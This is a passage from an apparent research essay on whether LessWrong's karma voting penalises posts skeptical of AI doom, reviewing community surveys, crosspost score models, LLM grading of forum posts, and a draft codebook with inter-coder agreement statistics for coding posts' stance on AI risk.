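LessWrong users run an unofficial community survey most years, which is the obvious place to look for the share of skeptics. The published results for 2023 and 2024 don't include a direct question about the probability of AI doom. The closest question is about any catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In 2023 its title asked for the risk but its text asked for the chance of *avoiding* such a catastrophe, so some people may have answered the wrong way round. In the corrected version in the 2024 results, the median answer among 236 people was 30%, a quarter answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered about 65% or more.

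These figures cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, so someone who puts the total risk at 10% can't consistently put the risk of such a catastrophe from AI above 10%. If 10% is the cutoff for skepticism, at least a quarter of those who answered were skeptical that AI will kill nearly everyone this century. The true share is probably higher, since some people with high answers must be worried mainly about other things. But the question misses anyone who expects AI to disempower humanity without killing most people.

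If a quarter of active commenters were skeptics, about four of the 16 limited users would be skeptics under a fair process. This estimate is rough because survey respondents are not the same group as active commenters. Only 279 people took the 2024 survey, half as many as the year before, and a third of them had never posted or commented. Nearly half did not consider themselves part of the AI alignment community. People who rarely discuss AI are unlikely to be downvoted for their views on it, so they don't belong in the comparison group.

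The surveys could also provide some evidence about the senior voters on whom the flagging rule relied. Of the 207 people who reported their karma in 2024, 32 had more than 1,000. Some respondents agreed to share their individual answers, so anyone could check whether these 32 gave higher odds of catastrophe than the rest, though with so few people only a large difference would stand out. As of June 2026, LessWrong's *Surveys* tag listed no results from the census that opened in December 2025. Adding one survey question about the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity would help more with this problem than another review of limited accounts.

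Other answers show some unease about the site's direction. The 2023 survey asked whether LessWrong's shift to so much alignment content had been good for the world. The average answer was 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 20% of respondents gave 4 or less. When the survey asked for the worst thing about LessWrong, common answers included "echo chamber" and AI content, though AI content was also a common answer for the best thing.

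### Two downvoted posts in favor of doom

Another user, apparently in the spring of 2023, looked through the 48 posts then under LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* tag, which is for posts meant to explain AI risk to people outside the field. Only two had negative scores, −8 and −12. Those two were also the only ones by authors whom the site marked as new, and each was its author's first post.

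Neither author seems to have been a skeptic. The user who did the counting had written one of the posts, *An example elevator pitch for AI doom*, which argues briefly for worrying about AI, based on how humans have treated weaker populations. The other post, *On urgency, priority and collective reaction to AI-Risks*, appears to share that concern, judging by its title and tag. Its score later recovered slightly and stood at −10 in June 2026.

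Two posts is a tiny sample, but the coincidence is hard to dismiss. The user presumably went looking because their own post had done badly, so its low score shouldn't count as a surprise. If the other negative score had fallen at random on one of the remaining 47 posts, there was about a 2% chance that it would be the only other newcomer's post.

Established authors did far better under the same tag. A post by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, about using slow-motion videos to convey AI risk had 241 points, and a transcript of a talk by Yudkowsky had 105. An account of an argument that *New York Times* readers received well had 212 when LessWrong listed it in October 2025. One post by a familiar name had only 32.

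The commenters mostly thought that the newcomers' posts weren't very good. One said that the elevator pitch deserved neither upvotes nor downvotes, given how much introductory material already existed, and that the other post lacked paragraph breaks and a clear conclusion. This commenter had judged the second post by its appearance, without reading it, and had not voted on it. The user who did the counting answered that a score between 0 and 5 would have been fair, and that −12 was very different from 5.

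Another commenter gave a reason that had little to do with the quality of either post. They mostly didn't want new people writing public materials until those people had thought concretely about the problem. Elsewhere on the site, a user suggested that LessWrong has so much AI safety writing that readers no longer want more unless it is really good. Both attitudes would lower the score of a newcomer's weak post about AI, whichever side it took.

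The count is more useful than its size suggests because nearly everything under the tag presumably treats AI risk as serious, so stance can't explain much of the difference in scores. A newcomer who agrees with the site can evidently still get −10, so a skeptical newcomer who gets −10 can't tell from the score alone whether readers objected to the skepticism. Skeptical newcomers might still do worse than these two did. Checking that would take a similar count of skeptical posts. Lightcone Infrastructure maintains a tag called "AI Risk Skepticism" that could serve as a starting point, although some posts under it may discuss skepticism in order to rebut it.

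### The famous critiques

People who reject the charge of bias rarely cite counts like these. More often they point out that critiques by Karnofsky and by Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, were once among the highest-scoring posts on LessWrong. They argue that this could not have happened if readers downvoted dissent.

It does refute some versions of the charge. Readers plainly don't downvote every criticism of the safety field's leading figures, and established users, whose votes count most, did not push these two down to low scores. It also fits one user's report that well-executed posts critical of the site's "leading lights" get lots of upvotes.

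However, Christiano is a poor example of a skeptic. His critique answered *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, which has 908 points under LessWrong's *AI Risk* tag. Christiano disputed many of those reasons and thought Yudkowsky far too confident, but his own *What failure looks like*, which has 416 points under the same tag, describes how humanity could gradually lose control to AI systems. Readers who upvoted his critique were choosing between two people who both take catastrophe seriously. Karnofsky's critique is a better example because it challenged the Singularity Institute's central assumptions about how advanced AI would work. But Karnofsky was already well known, as srdiamond complained at the time.

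Fame also matters here because losing the same number of points hurts a high-scoring post less. Suppose three established users strongly downvote every skeptical post on principle, taking off 29 points between them. A celebrated critique that would have reached 900 ends at 871, and nobody notices. An ordinary post that would have reached 20 ends at −9, which gives its author a reason to complain.

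Very high scores also depend on the size of the audience. If every vote moves a post by two points and 70% of voters approve, a post with 20 voters scores 16 and a post with 700 voters scores 560, though both are equally well liked. A public dispute between two of the best-known people in the field will attract many readers, so it could reach the top of the list even if a large minority downvoted it.

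When a commenter wrote that people get a lot further on LessWrong by promoting concern about AI than by dismissing it, a defender of the site pointed to a post offering a bet to people who expected advanced AI soon. The post had more than three times the karma of any other post published that day. This comparison is slightly better because using posts from the same day removes differences in how busy the site was. But the bet was about when advanced AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and an offer of real money is unusual enough to attract votes by itself.

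Monroe's list included only people who had been in trouble, and the defenders' examples have the opposite bias because they include only posts that did well. Neither set of examples shows what usually happens to a skeptical post. That requires a count that includes the posts nobody remembers.

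## What do analyses of scraped scores show?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an analysis that sorts LessWrong posts by their stance on AI risk and compares their scores, although the scores are public. The existing analyses provide indirect evidence. A few relate LessWrong scores to a post's topic or form of argument. Others cover neighboring sites, or sort posts by something close to stance without looking at how readers voted.

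### Where the scores come from

LessWrong and the EA Forum share much of their code. Both let the public query their databases through GraphQL, a language in which users list the fields they want. *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* includes a query that fetches the title, date, author, score, vote count and comment count of the 50 top posts.

The server accepts only the kinds of list that the developers have set up, so a user can't, for example, sort posts by a combination of score and number of votes. Researchers have to download everything and sort it themselves. FJehn (2021), in *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, could get only 5,000 EA Forum posts from one query, and a commenter supplied code that downloads one year of posts at a time. LessWrong now also documents a simpler interface, designed partly for AI agents, which returns posts and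 comments as plain text in lists of up to 100.

*From paperclips to bombs*, a study of how LessWrong writers describe AI risk, gives an idea of how much data researchers can collect from the site. The researchers collected 901 posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, along with 12,768 comments. For each post, they recorded the text, upvotes, number of comments and author's karma. They sorted 884 of the posts by whether the danger described was abstract, such as a superintelligence pursuing its own goals, or tangible, such as criminals misusing current systems. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before the release to 39.5% after it.

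That dataset has nearly everything a test of bias would need except a label for each post's stance on AI doom. The researchers studied how the framing of risk changed, not how readers scored each framing, and they used upvotes mainly to pick posts for close reading. Their categories wouldn't identify skeptics, because a post arguing that superintelligence will kill everyone and a post arguing that it won't would probably both count as abstract.

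The public data that can be scraped include a post's total score and its number of votes, but not who cast them or how each person voted. For example, a post might have 10 points from ten votes, not counting the author's own. Those could be ten upvotes worth 1 point each, or seven upvotes worth 2 points each and three downvotes that took off 4 points in total. The scraped data would be the same in both cases. Lightcone's staff can look up individual votes, but a team member has said that they do so only when investigating suspected abuse, such as targeted downvoting.

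Scrapes also don't include how many people read each post. When FJehn asked the EA Forum's server for view counts, it returned nothing, and Habryka explained that only administrators can see them. He worried that authors would treat views as a sign of quality and write to get more of them, which he thought would ruin many posts. That is a sensible reason, but without view counts, outsiders can't distinguish a skeptical post that 2,000 people read and mostly ignored from one that only 100 people opened.

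Scraped data also doesn't show when votes were cast. A scrape records the score on the day of the download, which may be far from the first day's score, as with the essay that recovered from −17 to −3. Early reactions might also influence later ones. In *LW anchoring experiment*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern tested informally whether a positive or negative first comment changes the karma a LessWrong article goes on to get. The estimated effect was medium to large, but the data didn't fit the distribution the calculation assumed, so there may be no effect. If there is one, a single hostile early comment could lead readers who have nothing against a skeptical post's stance to score it lower. Dated votes would help researchers look for this effect.

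### Scores from different years

A score of 40 means different things in different years. FJehn found that the EA Forum's average karma per post rose steadily from 2014 and leveled off around 2019. *Sort forum posts by* reports that at one point 32 of the forum's 50 highest-scoring posts were less than a year old, which suggests that growth later resumed.

Part of the rise came from a larger audience and part from votes being worth more points. A commenter on FJehn's analysis recalled that each vote on the EA Forum was worth one point until late 2018, when a new system doubled some users' votes and introduced strong votes. As far as the commenter knew, nobody reweighted earlier votes. When a LessWrong user plotted that site's ratio of karma to comments over time, another participant attributed a jump in the graph mostly to heavier votes and to changes in how authors' own votes counted.

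Changes like these could create a gap between skeptics and everyone else out of nothing. In this invented example, skeptical posts score exactly the site's average in both years:

| | Average score | Skeptical posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Later year | 40 | 10 | 90 |

Across both years, the skeptical posts average 25 points and the others about 31. The difference arises only because more of the skeptical posts date from the year when all scores were lower.

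FJehn corrected for this by dividing each post's karma by the average for the month it was posted. In the example, dividing by yearly averages would give both groups an average of exactly 1 and remove the false gap. The method would need some care on LessWrong, because the Inkhaven residents' posts raised the average for November 2025 to about 34. An ordinary post by anyone else that month, at about 28, would score 0.82 and seem to have done slightly worse than usual.

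Commenters found other weaknesses. One expected that the spread of scores had changed as well as the average, and suggested measuring how many standard deviations a post is above or below its month's average. With an average of 30, a post at 60 is outstanding if the standard deviation is 15 but unremarkable if it is 60. Others pointed out that people keep voting on old posts, which can't be corrected for without knowing when each vote was cast. One author's 2015 post stayed at around +10 for most of its life, then rose to +59 as readers returned to it with heavier votes. It ranked second among 2015 posts on FJehn's adjusted list, though its author was fairly sure that it hadn't attracted much interest at the time.

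Subtracting the author's own vote is hard because authors can withdraw their vote on an old post and cast it again at its current weight, which for a long-standing user may be several points more than the original. Comparing posts from the same few weeks is probably safest, although it leaves fewer posts to compare.

### The same text on two forums

The most informative analysis of LessWrong scores so far uses crossposts, posts that their authors published on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get*, an EA Forum user sorted 189 posts from March 6 to September 29, 2025, by topic and estimated how many LessWrong points each topic earned per EA Forum point.

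| Topic | Posts | LessWrong points per EA Forum point | LessWrong karma predicted for a post with 100 on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, hypothetical (risks, forecasts, stories) | 71 | 1.50 | 151 |
| AI safety, factual (news and events) | 32 | 0.80 | 81 |
| AI safety, practical (advice, hiring) | 31 | 0.97 | 97 |
| Choosing causes and maximizing good | 24 | 0.42 | 43 |
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 | 161 |
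| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 0.34 | 35 |

The model has one coefficient for each topic and nothing else:

LessWrong karma = (coefficient for the post's topic) × (EA Forum karma)

A post that appears on both the EA Forum and LessWrong has the same author, argument, length and tone on each site. If a post about AI scenarios and a post about animal welfare both have 100 points on the EA Forum, but 151 and 35 on LessWrong, the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain the gap.

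The EA Forum's readers have tastes of their own, and may upvote mediocre posts about animal welfare because they care about animals. Each coefficient is a ratio that reflects the tastes of both sites' readers, so a low one can mean that LessWrong's readers dislike a topic or that the EA Forum's readers especially like it. The same would apply to a post's stance. If skepticism lowered a post's score by a third on both sites, the ratio would show no penalty.

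An author can also be well known on one forum and unknown on the other, so the same post starts with a different automatic vote and reaches a different number of followers on each.

The model has no intercept, so it predicts that a post with no karma on the EA Forum will get none on LessWrong. The analyst chose this because it makes the coefficients easy to interpret, and admitted that some readers may upvote anything. But the choice can distort the results. Suppose every crosspost gets 20 points on LessWrong from the author's own vote and a few loyal readers, plus half a point for each point it has on the EA Forum. A topic whose posts all have 20 points on the EA Forum would get 30 on LessWrong, for a coefficient of 1.5. A topic whose posts all have 100 would get 70, for a coefficient of 0.7. The first topic would appear about twice as popular as the second, even though LessWrong treated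 both the same way.

The analyst reported that the model explains 59.4% of the variance in LessWrong karma (an adjusted R² of 0.594), but warned that this figure doesn't make much sense for a model of this kind. R² normally compares a model's errors with the errors from guessing the average score every time. When a model has no intercept, statistical software usually compares it with guessing zero every time, which is far easier to beat. If the standard deviation of the scores equaled their average, guessing the average for every post would give an R² of 0.5 when measured against guessing zero, and a value of 0.594 would correspond to an ordinary R² of only about 0.2. Even a high R² might only mean that posts popular on one forum tend to be popular on the other.

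Outliers are another problem, as the analyst acknowledged. An announcement of a new YouTube channel about AI got 243 points on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong, and leaving it out changed how the AI topics compared. In this kind of model, a post's weight in its coefficient grows with the square of its EA Forum karma, so that announcement counts as much as 37 posts with 40 points each. With only 11 posts about other causes, one or two unusual ones could change that coefficient a lot. The analyst gave no margins of error. The difference between 1.50 and 1.61 is probably meaningless, but it would be surprising if the much larger difference between 1.50 and 0.34 were entirely noise.

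Even if the coefficients are right, they measure a preference for topics rather than conclusions. The hypothetical category included every AI safety post that wasn't practical or factual, whatever its stance. One of the analyst's three examples, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, criticizes the forecasting behind a scenario whose website Lightcone built. LessWrong readers may simply enjoy arguments about the future of AI, on either side.

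The figure of 1.50 is also compatible with a severe penalty for skeptical posts. Assuming that skeptical and other posts did equally well on the EA Forum, the average would be 1.50 if 60 of the 71 posts took doom seriously and earned 1.65 LessWrong points per EA Forum point, while 11 skeptical posts earned 0.7. It would also be 1.50 if the skeptical posts earned 2.0 and the others 1.41.

The topic effect matters for any future count because it could hide a penalty on skeptical posts. The coefficients average about 1.1 across all 189 posts. If skeptical posts about AI scenarios earned 1.2, they would beat that average, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that LessWrong likes skeptics, even though those posts would be earning a fifth fewer points than other posts on the same topic.

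### Quality, controversy and ways of arguing

Matt Brooks and Alejandro Botas, fellows in a program on AI and human reasoning, used automatic grades to measure quality, rather than another forum's votes as crosspost comparisons do. They downloaded the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, and Botas had large language models (LLMs) grade every fourth post on a scale of 1 to 10. The models used written rubrics and relevant context from earlier posts. Some rubrics covered the soundness of the reasoning, the strength of the evidence, how well the level of detail suited readers, and overall quality. Others covered less admirable traits, such as how clickable the title was and how much debate the post was likely to provoke.

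Quality grades and controversy grades both rose with karma. In the comments, Botas added that quality was more closely tied to karma, while controversy was more closely tied to the number of comments. Quality grades matched karma better with more capable models and with more careful instructions. The match was about as close for posts written after the models' training data ended, so the models probably hadn't just memorized the scores.

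LessWrong voters probably behave similarly, since the two communities overlap so much. If they do, weak posts lose points whatever their stance, and part of any raw gap in scores could come from differences in quality. The result for controversy counts mildly against the idea that voters punish anything contentious. But posts on either side can provoke debate, and one calling for a halt to AI development might get the same controversy grade as one calling AI doom a fantasy.

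Using such grades to test for bias would be circular, because Botas treated a closer match with karma as a sign of a better grader. If voters mark skeptical posts down unfairly, a grader tuned to match karma will also grade those posts low, and the results will not show the penalty. Botas acknowledged that karma is a flawed measure of quality, and the approach is reasonable for building a writing assistant, which was one use of the work. The grades may also reflect the author's reputation, since a post's text can reveal who wrote it. The models' ratings of authors' fame were somewhat more closely related to the quality grades than to the ratings of attention-grabbing traits.

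FJehn measured controversy with a formula from Reddit that gives high values to posts with many votes split evenly between up and down. Many of the EA Forum's most controversial posts criticized organizations, norms or individual people, but several of its best-received posts were critical too. This resembles Arnold's grid for LessWrong, in which contrarian posts do either badly or very well. However, FJehn hadn't read most of the controversial posts and couldn't say whether they were worse. One commenter noted that the formula is very sensitive to the first downvote. A post with 50 upvotes scores 0 with no downvotes, 1.08 with one, and 1.17 with two.

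*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) compared the scores of different ways of arguing on LessWrong. Na and DeDeo first used text from Reddit's "Change My View" forum to sort about 1,500 words and two-word phrases into six groups, based on which ones tend to occur together in arguments. For example, phrases like "more likely" and "almost certainly" marked arguments from probability, and "never felt" marked personal ones. Na and DeDeo then applied the groups to 25,841 posts and 708,807 replies on LessWrong.

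LessWrong comments averaged 3.53 points. Comments dominated by personal language scored 0.54 above average, while those dominated by the language of probability scored 0.37 below. The lower scores for probability language are surprising because the site's moderators ask newcomers to give probabilities. In discussions of AI, the average was 3.13, personal comments had an advantage of 0.32, and probability language made almost no difference. None of the other four ways of arguing had a statistically significant effect in those discussions.

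These are averages over a huge number of comments, so they establish that LessWrong voters respond to how people argue, at least a little. A skeptic who writes impersonally might lose a fraction of a point for that alone. But the method doesn't separate skeptics' comments from those of people who expect doom, since "AI will almost certainly kill us" and "AI will almost certainly not kill us" contain the same marker. The effects are also small compared with the gap described by the user who found two equally rude comments at +10 and −7, which is about thirty times as large as the bonus for being personal.

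### A dataset that includes stance

The closest work to the missing analysis is a prototype from May 2026, *Automated Forum Profiles (beta)* (Guthmann, 2026). Guthmann used GPT-5.5 to score up to ten posts by each of the EA Forum's 30 highest-karma users on 41 scales. The results appear on *EA Forum cards*, a site that profiles each author. One scale measures views on existential risk from AI, from 1 for posts that dismiss the risk to 10 for posts that put a high probability on doom, with 5 for posts that give no sign either way. Three others rate rigor, originality and clarity.

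Even with the posts' karma added, these data wouldn't support a regression of score on stance and quality. Guthmann didn't run one, since the aim was to describe authors. The instructions to GPT-5.5 include each post's score "for your reference". If the model rates a post as more rigorous because the prompt shows that it has 200 points, then using rigor to predict the score partly uses the score to predict itself. The sample also has at most 300 posts, all by people whom the forum's voters have rewarded more than almost anyone else, so it would leave out a skeptic whom downvotes had driven away.

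Deleting one line of the instructions and drawing posts at random from all authors would easily fix both problems. An AI model also wrote the rubric, and Guthmann didn't endorse it. He said only that the results looked vaguely right at a quick glance, so the stance scale would need checking against human readers before anyone relied on it. Still, the prototype suggests that one person can now produce stance scores for hundreds of posts as a side project, so the effort of reading the posts no longer explains much of why there is no LessWrong study.

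### Hacker News

Two projects have analyzed posts on the technology site Hacker News. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach ran an automatic sentiment classifier over 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, against 28 for all posts. Dubach calls this a 27% premium, but the gap between negative posts and the rest is larger, because the overall average includes the negative posts. If negative posts made up 65% of the total, the others must have averaged about 14 points.

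Dubach used six classifiers, and all of them labeled more posts negative than positive, though the numbers varied. The negative posts were mostly criticism of technology, doubts about announcements and complaints about the industry, rather than personal attacks. Dubach doesn't claim that negativity earns points. Controversial subjects may attract both critical writing and attention.

The finding shows that a critical tone doesn't prevent a post from scoring well on a site with many technically minded readers, but little else about it applies to LessWrong. Hacker News readers can't downvote posts, so a post that half of them hate can still score well there. A post's tone also doesn't show which side it takes. On LessWrong, a prediction that AI will kill everyone would probably be classified as negative, and a cheerful explanation of why it won't would be classified as positive, but a skeptic's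 attack on the safety field would also be negative. Voters who reward negativity could therefore help either side.

The other project is closer to the subject of AI doom. *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026), made for April Fools' Day, used an AI model to judge how much "disgruntled AI pessimism" the top Hacker News posts and their top comments contained, going back to 2010. The model made over 300,000 judgments. The amount of pessimism had roughly doubled every year since ChatGPT's release and was at a record high in the weeks before the project appeared.

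This trend could mean that Hacker News voters increasingly reward pessimism, or only that more people write pessimistic posts. The project's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover only posts and comments that had already reached the top. If 20% of top posts were pessimistic, that would mean voters favor pessimism when 10% of all submissions are pessimistic, but disfavor it when 40% are. A LessWrong study that covered only the site's most popular posts would have the same flaw.

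The project's idea of doom also differs from LessWrong's. Someone who complains that AI is an overpriced fad that fills the internet with junk is disgruntled and pessimistic about AI, and would presumably get a high doom score. On LessWrong, the same person would count as a skeptic, because calling AI a fad implies that it won't kill anyone.

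## How can the stance of a post be coded?

To compare skeptical posts with others, a researcher must first decide which posts are skeptical. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions of the Israel-Gaza war, defines stance in the usual way, as a favorable, opposing or neutral view of a target. AI doom is an awkward target because it involves several questions, and people who agree on one often disagree on the rest.

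### Why a single scale fails

Placing each post on a single scale from doomer to optimist mixes views on how likely doom is, how soon advanced AI will arrive and whether to stop developing it. The prototype that scored EA Forum authors used such a scale, with GPT-5.5 instructed to give 8 to 10 to posts that put a high probability on doom, call for stopping AI or treat short timelines (forecasts that AI will soon reach some level of ability) as fact. Someone who expects superhuman AI within three years and thinks it will go well might therefore get the same 8 as someone who wants to halt development because even a 3% risk of extinction seems too high. The middle of the scale was ambiguous too, because a post arguing for even odds of catastrophe could end up next to one about hiring that took no view.

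Some evidence supports a single scale. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought others overstate catastrophic risks and wanted advanced AI sooner. People in the other expected AI to develop drives of its own and cared more about safety research.

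The clusters are loose, though. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, and it isn't obvious where they belong on the line.

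In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) came closest to coding stance on AI doom itself. They used LLMs to extract interview guests' conclusions about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast and label each one optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The LLMs then compared 9,182 pairs of opposite conclusions by different speakers and found that one person could hold both in 18% of the pairs. Where speakers did contradict each other, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about causes or forecasts, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and only 11% were about values. Coders should therefore record mainly what a post's author expects to happen and why.

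Coding a post by its stated probability of doom would be more precise, but people describe the same number very differently. Logan Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, called his own estimate of 2–20% "very low". One commenter replied that such a risk still made AI the most important thing in the world. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists estimates ranging from 2% to over 90% from people it describes as concerned about AI. With a cutoff of 10%, several of them would count as skeptics.

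The answer also depends on which outcome the number refers to. In 2023, Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. A study with a cutoff of 25% would classify him differently depending on which probability it used.

### A short codebook

A codebook is a set of written rules for labeling texts. This draft has separate questions for the parts that a single scale runs together:

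| Question | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to kill or permanently disempower humanity? | Under 10%; 10–90%; over 90%; not stated |
| How hard is alignment? | Probably manageable; unknown; very hard; not stated |
| When will dangerously powerful AI arrive? | Possibly soon; not soon; disputes a forecast without offering another; not stated |
| What should people do about the risk? | Halt development; take other strong measures; nothing special; not stated |
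| Whom does the post criticize? | Names of people or organizations; nobody |
| What is the tone? | Friendly; neutral; blunt; hostile |

Coders should label a post by what it asserts and ignore what they know about its author. Holden Karnofsky, for example, wrote LessWrong's best-known skeptical post, a critique from 2012, but the 2023 list gives his estimate on a related question as 50%. A coder who went by his later views would mislabel the critique. Coders should also ignore the comments and any claims that an author reports only to reject.

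When a post gives a number, coders should record the number and what it refers to, so that other researchers can try different cutoffs. They also need a rule for ranges, because the choice of midpoint changes the category of Zoellner's post. The ordinary midpoint of his 2–20% range is 11%, but the geometric midpoint, which suits quantities that vary by multiples, is about 6%.

Three real posts show how the codebook works in practice.

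In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano lists 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and 27 disagreements. He thinks powerful AI has a "good chance" of deliberately disempowering humanity and that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects AI's ability to improve itself to grow gradually, and he thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from failed experiments. He thinks nobody really knows how hard alignment is, though it may well be very hard. He also calls some of Yudkowsky's reasoning sloppy.

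The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, will kill or disempower everyone. He gets there by multiplying the chances that five successive steps go badly:

0.9 (someone builds superintelligence) × 0.3 (ordinary training doesn't align it) × 0.3 (better methods don't either) × 0.4 (no near-disaster leads people to shut it down) × 0.8 (it is able to take over) ≈ 0.026

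The third post, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), examines only the scenario's timelines forecast. In one of the forecast's curves, the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity before the end of 2029, however weak AI is at the start. This is a serious objection to the model, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone could also make it.

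| | Christiano | Bentham's Bulldog | titotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10–90% | Under 10% | Not stated |
| Alignment | Unknown | Probably manageable | Not stated |
| Timelines | Possibly soon | Not stated | Disputes a forecast |
| Policy | Not stated | Other strong measures | Not stated |
| Criticizes | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky and Soares | The *AI 2027* team |
| Tone | Blunt | Friendly | Blunt |

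Some of these codes are debatable. Christiano discusses policy at length but doesn't clearly recommend one, so another coder might choose "other strong measures". A worse problem is that Bentham's Bulldog, besides his 2.6%, gives about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Together, the two figures exceed 10%, which would move his post out of the skeptical category. The draft's first question should therefore specify that it covers only AI that acts against its makers' intentions.

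His post also shows why coders should ask about policy separately. His estimate is low, but he calls the situation dire, compares it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old, and wants the world to do much more about it. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, disagreed with him about the risk but wrote that he "gets the most important part right".

Coders should separate tone from stance because readers may downvote rudeness from anyone. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a response to titotal, thanks him for the substance but objects to the word "bad" in his title. If coders confuse tone with stance, they may label a polite skeptic neutral and a rude one skeptical. The skeptical group would then contain too many rude posts, and downvotes for rudeness would look like bias against skeptics.

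### How the category changes the result

If "skeptical" means that a post puts the risk of catastrophe below 10%, only Bentham's Bulldog's post qualifies. If the term also covers posts that reject a central assumption of the safety field, Christiano's probably qualifies, because he rejects the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself before it can do much else. Titotal's qualifies only if short timelines are a central assumption, which many people in the field would deny.

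These choices could reverse a study's result. Here are invented scores for 200 posts about AI risk:

| Kind of post | Posts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Argues that catastrophe is unlikely | 20 | 15 |
| Accepts serious risk but rejects leading arguments for it | 20 | 60 |
| Disputes only a timelines forecast | 10 | 45 |
| All others | 150 | 30 |

Under the narrow definition, skeptical posts average 15 and the rest about 34, so skeptics appear to do 19 points worse. If the top three rows all count as skeptical, skeptical posts average 39 and the rest 30, so skeptics appear to do 9 points better. Someone who wanted to defend or attack LessWrong could look at the scores first and then pick the definition that supports their side.

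The narrow definition seems better for the main result, because most of the complaints are about how people who doubt AI doom are treated. A study could report the other kinds of post separately. Either way, the researcher should publish the definition before downloading any scores.

### Two coders who can't see the score

Coders should work from copies of the posts that omit the author's name, score, vote count and comments, because a coder who knows that a post scored −12 may read an ambiguous passage as more dismissive than it is.

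Even with these removed, a post can still contain clues to its author or reception. Zoellner opens by predicting that the post won't be popular on LessWrong, and a later edit responds to confused commenters. Titotal mentions being a computational physicist. Anyone who knows the field well enough to code Christiano's post will probably recognize it from the title, and perhaps from the text alone. Coders can note which authors they recognize, and the researcher can check whether the result holds without those posts.

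Two people should code each post separately, because one person's labels give no idea of how much depends on that person's judgment. Suppose they code 100 posts:

| | Coder B: skeptical | Coder B: not skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: skeptical | 15 | 8 |
| Coder A: not skeptical | 7 | 70 |

They agree on 85 posts, which sounds good. But most posts aren't skeptical, so two careless coders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Coder A calls 23 posts skeptical and coder B calls 22 skeptical. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "skeptical" for 0.23 × 0.22, or about 5% of posts, and "not skeptical" for 0.77 × 0.78, or about 60%. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.65, and:

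kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A coder who marked every post "not skeptical" would agree with coder B 78% of the time and get a kappa of 0. The table has 30 posts that at least one coder called skeptical, but the coders agreed on only 15 of them. A study's skeptical group could therefore have as few as 15 posts or as many as 30, depending on how the coders settled their disagreements.

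Kappa can differ a lot between studies with nearly the same raw agreement. For *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people coded 150 sentences about the war in Ukraine as favoring something, opposing it or taking no stance. They agreed on 86%, barely more than in the example, but their kappa was 0.77. That implies they would have agreed on only about 39% by chance, presumably because the three labels were more evenly spread than the labels in the example.

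Stance coders in other studies have agreed less. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labeled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on just 15 of them. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was about 0.40. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated the stance of 200 AI-written answers on a scale. On average, two raters gave the same rating 54.5% of the time and chose the same side 75.9% of the time. One rater favored the middle of the scale more than the others did. These results are a reason to use a few broad categories, as the draft codebook does, instead of a scale with many points.

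Coders benefit from practicing together. For *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centers, two people went through an initial sample together until they agreed on the criteria for each label. They then hand-labeled 300 posts as a standard for judging LLMs. This is sensible, but two people who wrote the rules together may share understandings they never wrote down. On a subject as contentious as AI doom, a third coder who has only the written codebook would be a useful check. It would also help if one coder doubted AI doom and another took it seriously.

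### Can an LLM do the coding?

An LLM can code thousands of posts in a day, and it sometimes agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Beyond Polarization* compared the LLM and each of the four students with the consensus of the other three students. The LLM did at least as well as the student in 150 of 160 comparisons, though many of these may have been ties, which are common on a three-point scale. The LLM did less well on the Ukraine sentences, where its kappa was 0.62 with one person and 0.58 with the other, compared with 0.77 between the two people.

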